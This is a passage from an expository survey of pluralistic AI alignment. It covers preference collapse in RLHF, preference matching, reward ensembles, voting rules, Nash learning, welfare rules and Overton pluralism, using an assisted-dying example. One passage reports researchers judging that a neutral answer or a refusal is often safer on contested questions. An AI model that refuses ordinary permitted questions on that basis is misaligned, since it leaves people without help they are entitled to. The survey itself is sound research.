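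Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. They emphasize that this can happen even with a perfect reward model if the starting model is lopsided enough. For example, if the starting model assigns an answer zero probability, multiplying that by any reward still gives zero. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, the starting model usually assigned one answer a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so a long answer is usually much less probable than a short one.

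These calculations describe the optimum, which real training may not reach. Stopping training early reduces the exaggeration, but Xiao and colleagues object that the model is still moving toward the wrong target. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family doesn't remove the starting model's influence.

### Preference matching

Their remedy is to change the objective. In place of the KL penalty, the developer adds the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different answers. Training then maximizes

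average of r(x, y) − log π(y | x)

This works because the objective equals a constant minus the KL divergence of π from π*, the distribution in which each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r). The objective is therefore highest when π = π*. With two answers and a score gap of 0.20, π* assigns 55% probability to the answer "For", regardless of the starting model. Xiao and colleagues also prove that this correction is the only one of its kind, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum.

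Slocum and colleagues reach a similar method by splitting the KL penalty in two:

average of r + a × entropy of π + b × average of log π₀

The second term keeps answers varied and the third keeps them close to the starting model. Ordinary training sets both a and b to 1/β, so a developer can't ask for more variety without also keeping answers closer to the starting model. Preference matching sets a = 1 and b = 0. Slocum and colleagues let developers choose the two numbers separately. They found that their method worked best between ordinary training and a = 1, and that quality began to suffer at a = 1. They suggest noise in the data as one explanation. If a fifth of raters chose the worse answer by mistake, a model that matched them would make the same mistake a fifth of the time. Exaggerating the majority somewhat helps correct errors, but developers can't tell from the training data which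 disagreements are errors.

Raising a trained model's sampling temperature is not an adequate substitute, because it makes the choice of every token more random. At a temperature of 1.4, one of Slocum and colleagues' models began producing strings that weren't words.

Exact preference matching had the same problem in practice. Most possible strings of text are nonsense, and the entropy term pushes the model to spread its probability over them. Xiao and colleagues trained two models, and on the smaller one perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is, usually lower for more fluent text) was over 2,300, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. They therefore applied the entropy term only to answers to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. In their main comparison, this version reduced the divergence between the trained model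 and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the smaller model.

Along with that improvement, Llama's answers became more than twice as long and somewhat less fluent. Their measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method is supposed to increase variety. The test also measured agreement with the reward model's preferences, which may differ from people's. If Both is added to the two-camp example as a third answer, the fitted scores imply 38% For, 33% Both and 29% Against, while the users' first choices are 55% For, 0% Both and 45% Against. Preference matching would reproduce the fitted percentages, because its guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula or its extension to several answers.

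Near-duplicate answers also distort exact preference matching, because it treats each wording as a separate answer. If For has nine equally good wordings and Against has one, For's total share rises from 55% to 92%. The ordinary penalty avoids this because the nine wordings share the starting model's probability of answering For. A developer who removes the starting model's bias also loses this protection, and would need a way to match opinions rather than strings of text.

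### Several reward functions instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) keep opposed views separate by training a weighted ensemble of reward functions in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They call the ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the functions that score one answer higher have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer that answer.

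The two-camp example needs only two functions. One ranks the answers For, Both, Against and has a weight of 0.55, and the other ranks them in the opposite order and has a weight of 0.45. The developer trains a separate policy on each function, then picks a policy at random for each conversation, with probability equal to its function's weight. Under strong optimization, one policy always argues For and the other always argues Against, but the overall split stays at 55 to 45 because the weights set it, regardless of β.

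The method uses only how the votes on each pair divided, so it is easy to apply to existing data that doesn't record who made each judgment. But very different populations can produce the same votes. Suppose 25 users rank the answers For, Both, Against, and 15 users hold each of the other five possible rankings. For still beats Both 55 to 45, Both beats Against 55 to 45, and For beats Against 55 to 45, exactly as in the two-camp example. Yet 30 of these users put Both first, compared with none in the two-camp example. An ensemble calibrated on the comparisons could reproduce either population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't show which answer people would choose from a larger set, and that developers would have to ask for rankings or best-of-several choices to find out.

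The number of functions needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of people. Halpern and colleagues prove that an average squared error of ε is possible with a number of functions proportional to 1/ε. The reason is much the same as in opinion polling. If 25 randomly chosen people vote on a pair, the expected squared error of the result is at most 0.01 (a typical miss of 10 percentage points), however large the population is. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers instead add one function at a time, training each on the errors left by the previous ones.

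They tested this on four datasets, three with human judgments and one with simulated ones. Ensembles of two to four functions matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single function that picks a winner for each pair, and improvement leveled off at around six functions. That baseline is easy to beat, since it predicts 100% even when people split 55 to 45. An ordinary Bradley–Terry score can express a 55% preference, and in the two-camp example its predictions are within about two points of the true shares. The better argument for the ensemble is that each function represents a coherent outlook, and a policy trained on that function keeps it.

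### Evidence on models' actual output

The first evidence that tuning narrows a model's opinions came from surveys in 2023 and 2024. Sorensen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and compared their answer distributions with those of people in several countries. These are the Jensen–Shannon distances for four pairs of models before and after tuning:

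| Model | US, before | US, after | Japan, before | Japan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Every tuned model was further from the human answers than its untuned version. A personality questionnaire gave the same result except for GPT-3, where the tuned model was closer. However, Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that the tuned GPT-3 model was trained from the untuned one. The untuned models did not match people well either. Every model in the table was further from both American and Japanese respondents than those two groups were from each other (0.26). All these models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

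Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, interpret the narrowing differently, suggesting that tuning moves variety from across separate answers to within a single answer. They asked Llama 2 models 434 short questions on controversial topics, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4 classify the answers. The untuned model usually answered yes or no, while the tuned model gave many more answers that presented both sides. The tuned model's answers were also about eleven times as long and more consistent from one sample to the next. On a second set of questions, which were open-ended, content that only the untuned model included was usually unhelpful.

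This is a good explanation for some of the lost variety, and it shows that a low diversity score can hide an improvement. But it can't explain the multiple-choice results, where the model has to pick one option. A two-sided answer also doesn't show how many people hold each view, so a model can get better at covering opinions while getting worse at matching how common each one is.

More recent studies have compared free-form writing. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with responses from 21 models. Preferences varied widely within each country, but the models' English responses matched only 41% of them. The study also found that candidate answers sampled in the usual way were too similar for common training methods to learn some widespread preferences. This limits every method described above, because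 raters can't show a preference for an answer they never see.

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measured how much of the range of human responses a model covers. They used people's responses to three creative tasks: finding unusual uses for everyday objects, listing unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. Software placed every text in a space where similar texts lie close together, and a human response counted as covered if at least one model response was near it. As a benchmark, the researchers used a second group of human responses, equal in number to the model's.

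| Task | Covered by models | Covered by other people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 35% | 89% |
| Unrelated words | 39% | 89% |
| Fan fiction | 47% | 89% |

Models fell furthest behind on the more unusual human responses. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage to 50–55%, and pooling several models' responses brought diminishing gains. Yang and colleagues tested only open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current systems. The tasks also involved creativity, not opinion, and measured whether models ever produced a given human response, not how often.

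Book reviews are closer to disputed questions. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) grouped the sentences of readers' reviews by the points they made, then looked for the same points in reviews written by models including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5. Some combinations of model and prompt came close to covering the full range, but rarer points still appeared too seldom, as one would expect if models had become better at covering views than at matching their frequencies. The models also varied widely, and asking GPT-4.1 mini to write each review as a different invented person made its reviews less alike. Some of the narrowness may therefore come from how people prompt a model, and its developer could reduce that part without retraining.

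### Advice by lottery

Even if a model matched the population's spread of opinion perfectly, a person asking it for advice would see one randomly drawn answer rather than the whole distribution, and might get the opposite advice by asking again.

The lottery also doesn't give more users the answer they prefer. In the two-camp example, users would get their own camp's answer 50.5% of the time on average (0.55² + 0.45²), while a model that always argued For would satisfy 55% of them. The argument for matching therefore has to rest on the value of keeping minority views in circulation, even though individual users then receive answers at random. If users want to know how opinion divides, the model can tell them. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meister and colleagues, which found that models were generally more accurate when they stated a population's distribution of opinion than when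 they tried to reproduce it through repeated answers.

Someone must also choose which population the model should match. Its users, a country's citizens and the world's adults may divide differently on assisted dying. Sorensen and colleagues raise this question about general-purpose models like ChatGPT, and point out that for many open-ended questions there are no data on how often people would give each response. Matching a broad population can also hide serious errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that reversed these figures when answering as a member of each group would still match the overall 50/50 split. Checking each group separately would expose the error, but surveys have fewer respondents per group than overall, so estimates of the opinions to match would be less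 certain.

A model that matches a population's spread of opinion also reproduces its harmful and false views. If 10% of the population supports persecuting a minority, the model will support it in a tenth of its relevant answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers and matching the proportions among those. Xiao and colleagues limit matching to prompts that have no single correct answer, which should exclude popular factual errors. Both restrictions are sensible, but they require someone to decide which views are reasonable and which questions are open, a judgment the design seemed to avoid.

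Pairwise-calibrated ensembles allow a more mechanical filter. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often without losing much calibration. However, this filter detects unpopularity rather than harm, so it would keep a harmful view with wide support and might remove a harmless but eccentric one. It also has little to remove on closely divided questions. In the two-camp example, the majority's ranking disagrees with a randomly chosen user 45% of the time and the minority's 55% of the time, so neither stands out.

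Several supporters of the approach don't recommend it for disputed questions from ordinary users. Halpern and colleagues write that they don't want a model to mirror the population on highly contested or sensitive issues, and that a neutral answer or even a refusal is often safer, although the framing of an apparently neutral answer may be biased. They suggest random sampling mainly for creative work, such as stories and images, where users benefit from variety. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, mention sampling but also suggest showing several good responses when people legitimately disagree.

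The design makes most sense when the user needs the distribution itself. The examples Sorensen and colleagues list are simulating populations, trying out survey questions before putting them to people, and studying the internet as a record of culture. The usual objections largely don't apply to these uses. A researcher testing a survey, for example, collects many answers rather than one, has already chosen a population, and may need to include offensive opinions because real respondents hold them.

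## Choosing one answer by an explicit voting rule

Someone who asks for advice usually wants one answer rather than a random draw from a distribution of answers. If a model gives everyone the same answer, its developer has to combine conflicting judgments somehow. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the method openly instead of inheriting whatever rule the training objective contains. They look to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. They expect a deliberate choice to be fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect broader input to improve accuracy on factual questions, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

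An example of theirs with 23 voters and three options shows how much can depend on the rule.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first choices, which is C, and then elects A by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the majority result for each pair of options. Here those results form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so the method drops the one with the narrowest margin, A over B, and elects B.

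Conitzer and colleagues suggest several ways to use such a rule. In the simplest version, several people rank the same candidate answers, the chosen rule merges their rankings, and the reward model trains on the merged ranking. In another, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developer then predicts ratings for a representative sample of the population and combines them. The same predictions could also decide a simulated election each time a user asks a question, with no further training of the language model. Using predictions greatly reduces the polling needed, but a person's age or religion is only a rough guide to their view on assisted dying, so the simulated voters may not vote as the real ones would.

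### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The best-known result in social choice theory is a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow asked for four things:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and transitive, so if it puts x above y and y above z, it puts x above z.
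- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. One particular person's preferences would always prevail, whatever anyone else wanted.

A reward model that can set each answer's score freely meets the first three conditions on a fixed list of answers. It isn't a dictatorship, so it must break the fourth, as the two-camp example shows. When the 45 users moved Both above Against, nobody changed which of For and Both they preferred, yet Both overtook For in the Borda count. Conitzer and colleagues report that the general lesson of later research is to weaken the fourth condition, which leaves many usable rules.

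The theorem does not prove that every way of combining preferences is unfair, though it is sometimes read that way. Its first condition requires a rule to handle every possible combination of preferences, so a rule may still meet the other three conditions for the electorates that actually occur. The theorem also applies only to rankings. If people's ratings were comparable, so that one person's 4 meant the same as another's, averaging them would satisfy the natural equivalents of all four conditions.

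A language model also differs from Arrow's setting because it has to produce only an answer, or probabilities for several answers, rather than a complete collective ranking. A similar impossibility theorem covers rules that pick a single winner. However, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a 2020 proof that one rule that outputs probabilities satisfies Arrow's main conditions, suitably restated.

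Finally, nobody can list all the answers a model might write, and the people who judge them are only a sample. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) proves that Arrow's problem remains when a voting rule uses only some people's preferences on some issues, if each issue has three or more possible outcomes. No such rule can satisfy probabilistic versions of unanimity and independence together with a convergence condition. With two outcomes the problem disappears, and a majority vote on a large enough sample comes close to the best available result for the population. A developer could therefore avoid the theorem on yes-or-no questions, but an open question about assisted dying has many more than two possible answers.

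### Opinions on a single line

Arrow's first condition is often stronger than necessary, because opinions tend to have some structure. Suppose the possible answers lie on a line, and each user has a favorite point and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. Then the median user's favorite answer beats every other answer in a majority vote. Any answer to its left loses, because the median user and everyone further right prefer the median user's favorite, and they make up at least half the population. The same argument works for answers to the right. Political scientists call this the median voter theorem.

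In the two-camp example, the median user belongs to the larger camp, even though the word "median" suggests a moderate. If users are ordered from Against through Both to For, the first 45 favor Against and the next 55 favor For, so the 50th and 51st both favor For. The majority winner is therefore For, the same answer that majority capture would produce.

If six of the 55 came to like Both best, it would win, because the median would then fall among those six. If instead all 45 opponents switched to Both, For would still win 55 to 45. Under majority voting, then, moderation can change the result only if it happens in the larger camp. Under the Borda count, Both would win if 11 of the 45 switched to it.

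### When majorities go in a circle

In many disputes, the positions can't be ordered along a single line. Suppose the model has three possible answers about assisted dying: legalize it for the terminally ill (A), keep the ban (B), or legalize it for any adult who asks (C).

| Users | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

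The 35 oppose assisted dying, but if the law has to allow it, they don't want officials deciding whose life is worth ending. They therefore rank A last, even though it falls between the other two on a scale from a ban to open access. Every user's ranking is coherent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle: 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. Whichever answer the model gives, a majority would rather have a different one.

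Scores can't represent a cycle, because A can't score higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A all at once. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can reproduce every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. In this example, the best-fitting scores imply that 48% of users prefer A to B, when 65% do. B has the highest Borda count, at 0.55 compared with 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C, so a strongly optimized model would argue for keeping the ban.

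A maximal lottery avoids breaking the cycle at an arbitrary point. It assigns probabilities to the answers so that, on average, users prefer an answer drawn from the lottery to any given rival at least half the time. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. B beats C by 50 points, C beats A by 20 and A beats B by 30, so A, B and C get probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

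Against B, for example, the lottery picks A 50% of the time and wins 65% of those comparisons. It picks B 20% of the time, a tie that counts as half a win, and C 30% of the time, winning 25% of those comparisons. Its total win rate is 32.5 + 10 + 7.5 = 50%, and it also wins 50% against A and C. B gets the lowest probability even though it has the highest Borda count.

### Nash learning

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models. Its method begins with a preference model that takes two answers together and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. Because the model doesn't score each answer separately, it can learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

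Training then becomes a game between two policies. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and its score is the probability that people prefer its answer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. In one version of the algorithm, the model being trained competes against a blend of its current version and the starting model. A KL penalty keeps both policies close to the starting model. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that, without this penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

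Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy can reflect a divided population better than RLHF. In their example, there are three answers and three groups, and each group cares about a different pair of answers and is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Nash policy gives the three answers with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. RLHF under strong optimization always gives the same answer. If the first group grew from slightly below a third of the population to slightly above it, RLHF would switch abruptly to a different answer, whereas the Nash probabilities would hardly change.

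This advantage depends on the cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that the unpenalized Nash policy mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others by majority. In the two-camp example, For beats both alternatives, so Nash learning gives everyone that answer. If the split changed from 51–49 to 49–51, the policy would switch from always arguing For to always arguing Against. The method therefore doesn't protect the minority when users divide into two clear camps.

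Liu and colleagues are more optimistic because they expect majority winners to be rare. They assume that raters' rankings are drawn at random, from a family of distributions that includes the case where all rankings are equally likely. As the number of candidate answers n increases, a cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain and a majority winner becomes unlikely. With three raters, the chance of a winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Random rankings may be a fair model of tastes in wording or style. On a disputed question, however, people usually rank answers according to their position. People who argue for assisted dying, for example, don't rank the arguments against it at random. This makes a majority winner much more likely than the random model implies.

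Munos and colleagues ran their experiment on text summarization, so it offers no direct evidence about political or moral disagreement. A maximal lottery also still draws its answer at random, so it has the same drawbacks for people seeking advice as sampling from the population's opinions.

### How much value a rule can lose

Majority winners and cycles depend only on how users rank the answers, but a developer may care more about how much users value the answers they get. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly a method can do by this standard. Each user values each answer between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the highest average value that any policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average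 value they could have had.

The analysis assumes that each person chooses by their own Bradley–Terry formula. Someone who values x at u(x) and y at u(y) picks x with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where η describes how sharply choices follow values. (Gölz and colleagues write β for this number, which has nothing to do with optimization strength.) If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

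(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

Maximal lotteries and Nash learning achieve exactly this figure. For RLHF without a KL penalty, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound equal to the square of this figure. When η is large, the true worst case for RLHF without the penalty is at least about η, which is twice the Nash figure.

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee (Nash learning) | Proven ceiling for RLHF without a penalty |
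|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because inconsistent choices reveal how strongly people feel. Someone who slightly prefers x will sometimes pick y, while someone who strongly prefers x almost never will. Above a certain point, though, stronger feelings barely change the choice probabilities.

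For example, suppose 20 users value one answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while another 80 value that answer at 0 and every alternative at 0.1. At η = 5, the 20 choose their favorite 99% of the time, and the 80 choose it 38% of the time because they only slightly prefer the alternatives. The favorite wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. The data therefore don't distinguish the favorite from the rest, even though its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

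In the two-camp example, users always pick the answer they prefer, so η is effectively infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. Suppose every user values their first choice at 1, Both at 0.9 and their last choice at 0. Both averages 0.9 and For only 0.55, but Nash learning still picks For. If the same users chose less consistently, with η = 5, the 55% who prefer For would pick Both over it 38% of the time. Both would then beat For 65% to 35% across all users, and Nash learning would choose Both.

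With a KL penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to any policy that stays equally close to the starting model, but RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with η. In an example constructed by Gölz and colleagues, raters mostly compare answers with a popular response that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misjudges the remaining answers, and the penalty restricts training to choosing among those. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the starting model itself, as they often do. A 2026 follow-up that shares an author with their paper is subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, which suggests a milder verdict. The comparison between Nash learning and RLHF also concerns worst cases, so it doesn't establish that Nash learning would serve a typical population better.

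### Average, worst-off and Nash welfare

Distortion takes the highest average as the goal, but a developer might want something else. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2. A rule that looks after the worst-off prefers the first answer, because its minimum is 2 instead of 1. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values together, also prefers the first. For one person from each half, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3. (Nash welfare and Nash learning share only the name of the mathematician John Nash.)

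The choice of rule matters in the two-camp example, where people rate their first choice 5 and their last choice 1. If the rule is to take the average rating, Both beats For only if everyone rates Both above 3.2. That threshold falls to 2.4 under Nash welfare and to 1 under the worst-off rule.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-off rule to groups of users. It fits a separate reward model to each group and trains the policy to raise the lowest group's reward. If the policy can mix answers, the result in the two-camp example may be a coin toss between For and Against, which gives each camp an average of 3. The same would be true if the camps were split 95 to 5. Supporters of the worst-off rule would accept this, since the rule exists to stop group size from deciding everything. But the rule gives great influence to whoever defines the groups. A single user with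 extreme tastes could control the result if the developer counted that user as a group.

Comparing groups also requires a common scale, which pairwise preferences don't supply. Adding ten points to all of one group's Bradley–Terry scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but could change which group appears worst off. Nash welfare also depends on the scale. If ratings ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the 45 opponents would rate For at 0, making its product 0, and Both would win with any positive rating. If For and Against were the only options on that scale, Nash welfare would be highest when the model argued For 55% of the time, exactly matching the population's split. Distributional pluralism can therefore follow from a welfare rule.

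One comparison per person isn't enough for either of the more egalitarian rules, because it can't distinguish opposed camps from people who don't care. A second question to the same person can help, since indifferent people asked twice about the same pair give the same answer only half the time, while committed people repeat themselves. In practice, developers would ask about different pairs and look for similar patterns. Halpern and colleagues add that, where two comparisons per person reveal the makeup of the population, a developer can optimize any welfare function. However, consistency is an imperfect sign of how much people care, because someone can be completely sure which of two answers is better and still think the difference hardly matters.

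### When raters misreport

The discussion so far has assumed that raters are honest. But raters who know how a developer combines their judgments may get a result they prefer by misreporting them. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) notes that a language model's raters could use untruthful feedback to pull the combined preference toward their own. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, theorems from the 1970s show that under every reasonable voting rule, voters can sometimes benefit from voting insincerely.

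Under the Borda count, the 45 opponents in the two-camp example could pretend to like Both best. Both would then beat For, which they like less. The 55 might try a similar trick by ranking Both last, but this can backfire. If the 45 are honest, everyone appears to prefer Against to Both. The Borda count of Against then rises to 0.725, and it wins even though the majority likes it least.

Averaging numerical ratings gives evaluators a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine an evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3 while two others give it a 6. An honest rating makes the average 5. By rating it 0 instead, the evaluator lowers the average to 4, which is closer to the 3 they want. The median would be 6 either way, so exaggerating would not help. Using the median prevents this kind of manipulation as long as each evaluator only wants the final rating to be closer to the one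 they think the response deserves.

On a disputed question this protection has a drawback, because the majority can get its way without lying. Suppose all 100 users honestly rate Both 4. If the highest average wins, honest ratings give Both the win with 4.0, but the 55 users who prefer For can rate Both 1 instead, which lowers its average to 2.35 and lets For win with 3.2. If the highest median wins, For wins even when everyone is honest, since its median rating is 5, compared with 4 for Both and 1 for Against.

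Full strategyproofness may be too strict a requirement for a training method, so *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines an approximate version that allows labelers a small incentive to misreport. How much this matters in practice depends on who gives the feedback. Paid raters who follow guidelines have little reason to try to sway the result, but users who care about assisted dying might, and some could open several accounts. Conitzer and colleagues note that social choice theorists already study rules under which nobody gains by voting under false names. The risk of manipulation would grow if developers followed their main advice and published the rule.

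### Looking for statements that both camps accept

The rules so far choose from a given list of answers. Another option is to search for an answer that people on both sides would endorse, and Halpern and colleagues describe several projects of this type. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Find Agreement Among Humans with Diverse Preferences* (2022), Bakker and colleagues trained a model to write consensus statements, an approach that Conitzer and colleagues compare to their own proposal for simulated collective decisions. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents the Habermas Machine, which mediates group deliberations.

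A cross-camp rule formally requires agreement between camps. The most familiar example is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write notes that add context to posts. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who have tended to disagree with each other in the past agree that it is helpful. In the two-camp example, such a rule rejects For because none of the 45 opponents approve of it, even though all 55 supporters do. It accepts Both if users approve of their top two answers. The sizes of the camps make no difference, so a larger majority couldn't force its answer through, but a small camp could block every answer.

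Public-input exercises seek agreement on principles instead of individual answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues used public input to write the principles for training a language model. Conitzer and colleagues cite this work and a similar effort by OpenAI as better grounded than the first such list, which Anthropic's researchers said they had assembled in a fairly ad hoc way. People who disagree about conclusions may well agree on principles, but Halpern and colleagues point out that choosing principles is itself a way of aggregating preferences, and that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict. For example, nearly everyone might support both respecting personal autonomy and protecting vulnerable people, but the two principles conflict on assisted dying.

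Critics say that consensus methods favor bland statements, because a platitude offends nobody. We can test this criticism against different voting rules by inventing ratings for a platitude and a proposal. The platitude is that assisted dying is a difficult issue, and the proposal is to allow it only for terminally ill people who have been offered good palliative care.

| Answer | Rating by the 55 | Rating by the 45 | Average | Nash welfare (geometric mean) | Lower of the two ratings |
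|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 5 | 1 | 3.20 | 2.42 | 1 |
| Against | 1 | 5 | 2.80 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Platitude | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Proposal | 4 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.5 |

Only the worst-off rule chooses the platitude. The average and Nash welfare both choose the proposal, and a majority vote chooses For. The result of a cross-camp rule depends on its threshold. If each camp's rating had to reach 3, only the platitude would pass, but if 2.5 were enough, the proposal would pass too.

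The charge of blandness is fair against rules that give each camp something close to a veto, and weaker against the rest. Even under a veto, a more substantive statement will win if both camps rate it above the platitude. Someone has to have written such a statement, though, and language models might be good at searching for one. Asking raters whether an answer is informative, as well as whether they accept it, would also make it harder for platitudes to win. Many people would agree that assisted dying is a difficult issue, but far fewer would call that a useful answer.

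### Who gets a vote

All of these rules need a list of voters. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect, which includes people who never use it. Small children and animals can't easily state preferences, so someone else might have to represent them. Asking everyone is impractical, so the developer could pick a representative sample, as the organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their votes. In practice, developers have mostly recruited evaluators through online labor markets and data-labeling companies.

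Sample size matters more under majority rules than under averages, because a small shift can reverse the result. PKU-SafeRLHF was labeled by 28 raters. If a developer randomly chose that many people from a population split 55 to 45, the less popular side would win 23% of the time and tie 13% of the time. With 1,000 randomly chosen people, it would win less than 0.1% of the time. But a large sample from a labor market could still be lopsided, and adding more people from the same market wouldn't help.

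Giving every evaluator an equal vote is also a design choice. Elections normally treat all ballots alike, but Conitzer and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI feedback should do the same. Some evaluators know more than others, and some copy each other's opinions. Giving a doctor's vote extra weight makes sense if the question is whether a drug is safe. It is harder to defend if the question is whether assisted dying should be legal, because a doctor knows more about the procedure but has no special authority on how to weigh autonomy against protecting life.

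## Presenting every reasonable view

A developer needs a voting rule only when it must choose a single answer, and a written reply can include more than one view. Professional advisers often present several. A lawyer, for example, may set out the case for settling and the case for going to trial, then leave the choice to the client. Under Overton pluralism, a language model should do the same on disputed questions, stating each serious view well enough that the people who hold it would recognize it as their own.

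In the two-camp example, such a model would give all 100 users a full version of Both. The answer would be the same whether the camps split 55 to 45 or 45 to 55, so a small shift in opinion couldn't reverse it, as it can under majority rule. Nobody would get their advice by lottery, and users with firm opinions would see the best case against their views. Sorensen and colleagues add that models often give confident but inconsistent advice, which affects what users go on to think. They expect a range of answers to encourage deliberation over snap judgment.

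### Correct answers, reasonable answers and the window

The name comes from political science, where the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues adapt it with three definitions:

- A correct answer is one that people can verify conclusively, or that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with.
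- A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example on safety grounds.
- The Overton window is the set of all reasonable answers to a question.

A response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains or synthesizes all the reasonable answers to a question. It fails if it gives only one of them or includes an unreasonable one.

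Either evidence or popularity alone can therefore make an answer count as reasonable. This protects well-argued minority views but could also let in popular falsehoods. Sorensen and colleagues intend the window for questions that have no established correct answer, which excludes the clearest falsehoods, but disputed questions usually involve factual claims too. For example, whether assisted dying should be legal depends partly on how well safeguards work in places that already allow it, and a popular belief about those safeguards may be wrong.

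### Hedging and coverage

An evasive answer to the assisted-dying question might read:

> Assisted dying is a complex and deeply personal issue. People hold strong views on both sides, and the law varies from place to place. It may help to reflect on your own values and talk to people you trust.

An answer that states both cases might read:

> Supporters argue that a dying person of sound mind should be able to choose when to end their suffering, just as they can already refuse treatment that would keep them alive. They think it cruel to make someone endure a death they don't want, and believe that independent medical assessments can prevent abuse. Opponents argue that the law should never allow one person to help end another's life. They fear that a right to die would come to feel like a duty to people who are old, disabled or afraid of being a burden, and they doubt that any assessment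 could detect that pressure. They want better palliative care instead.

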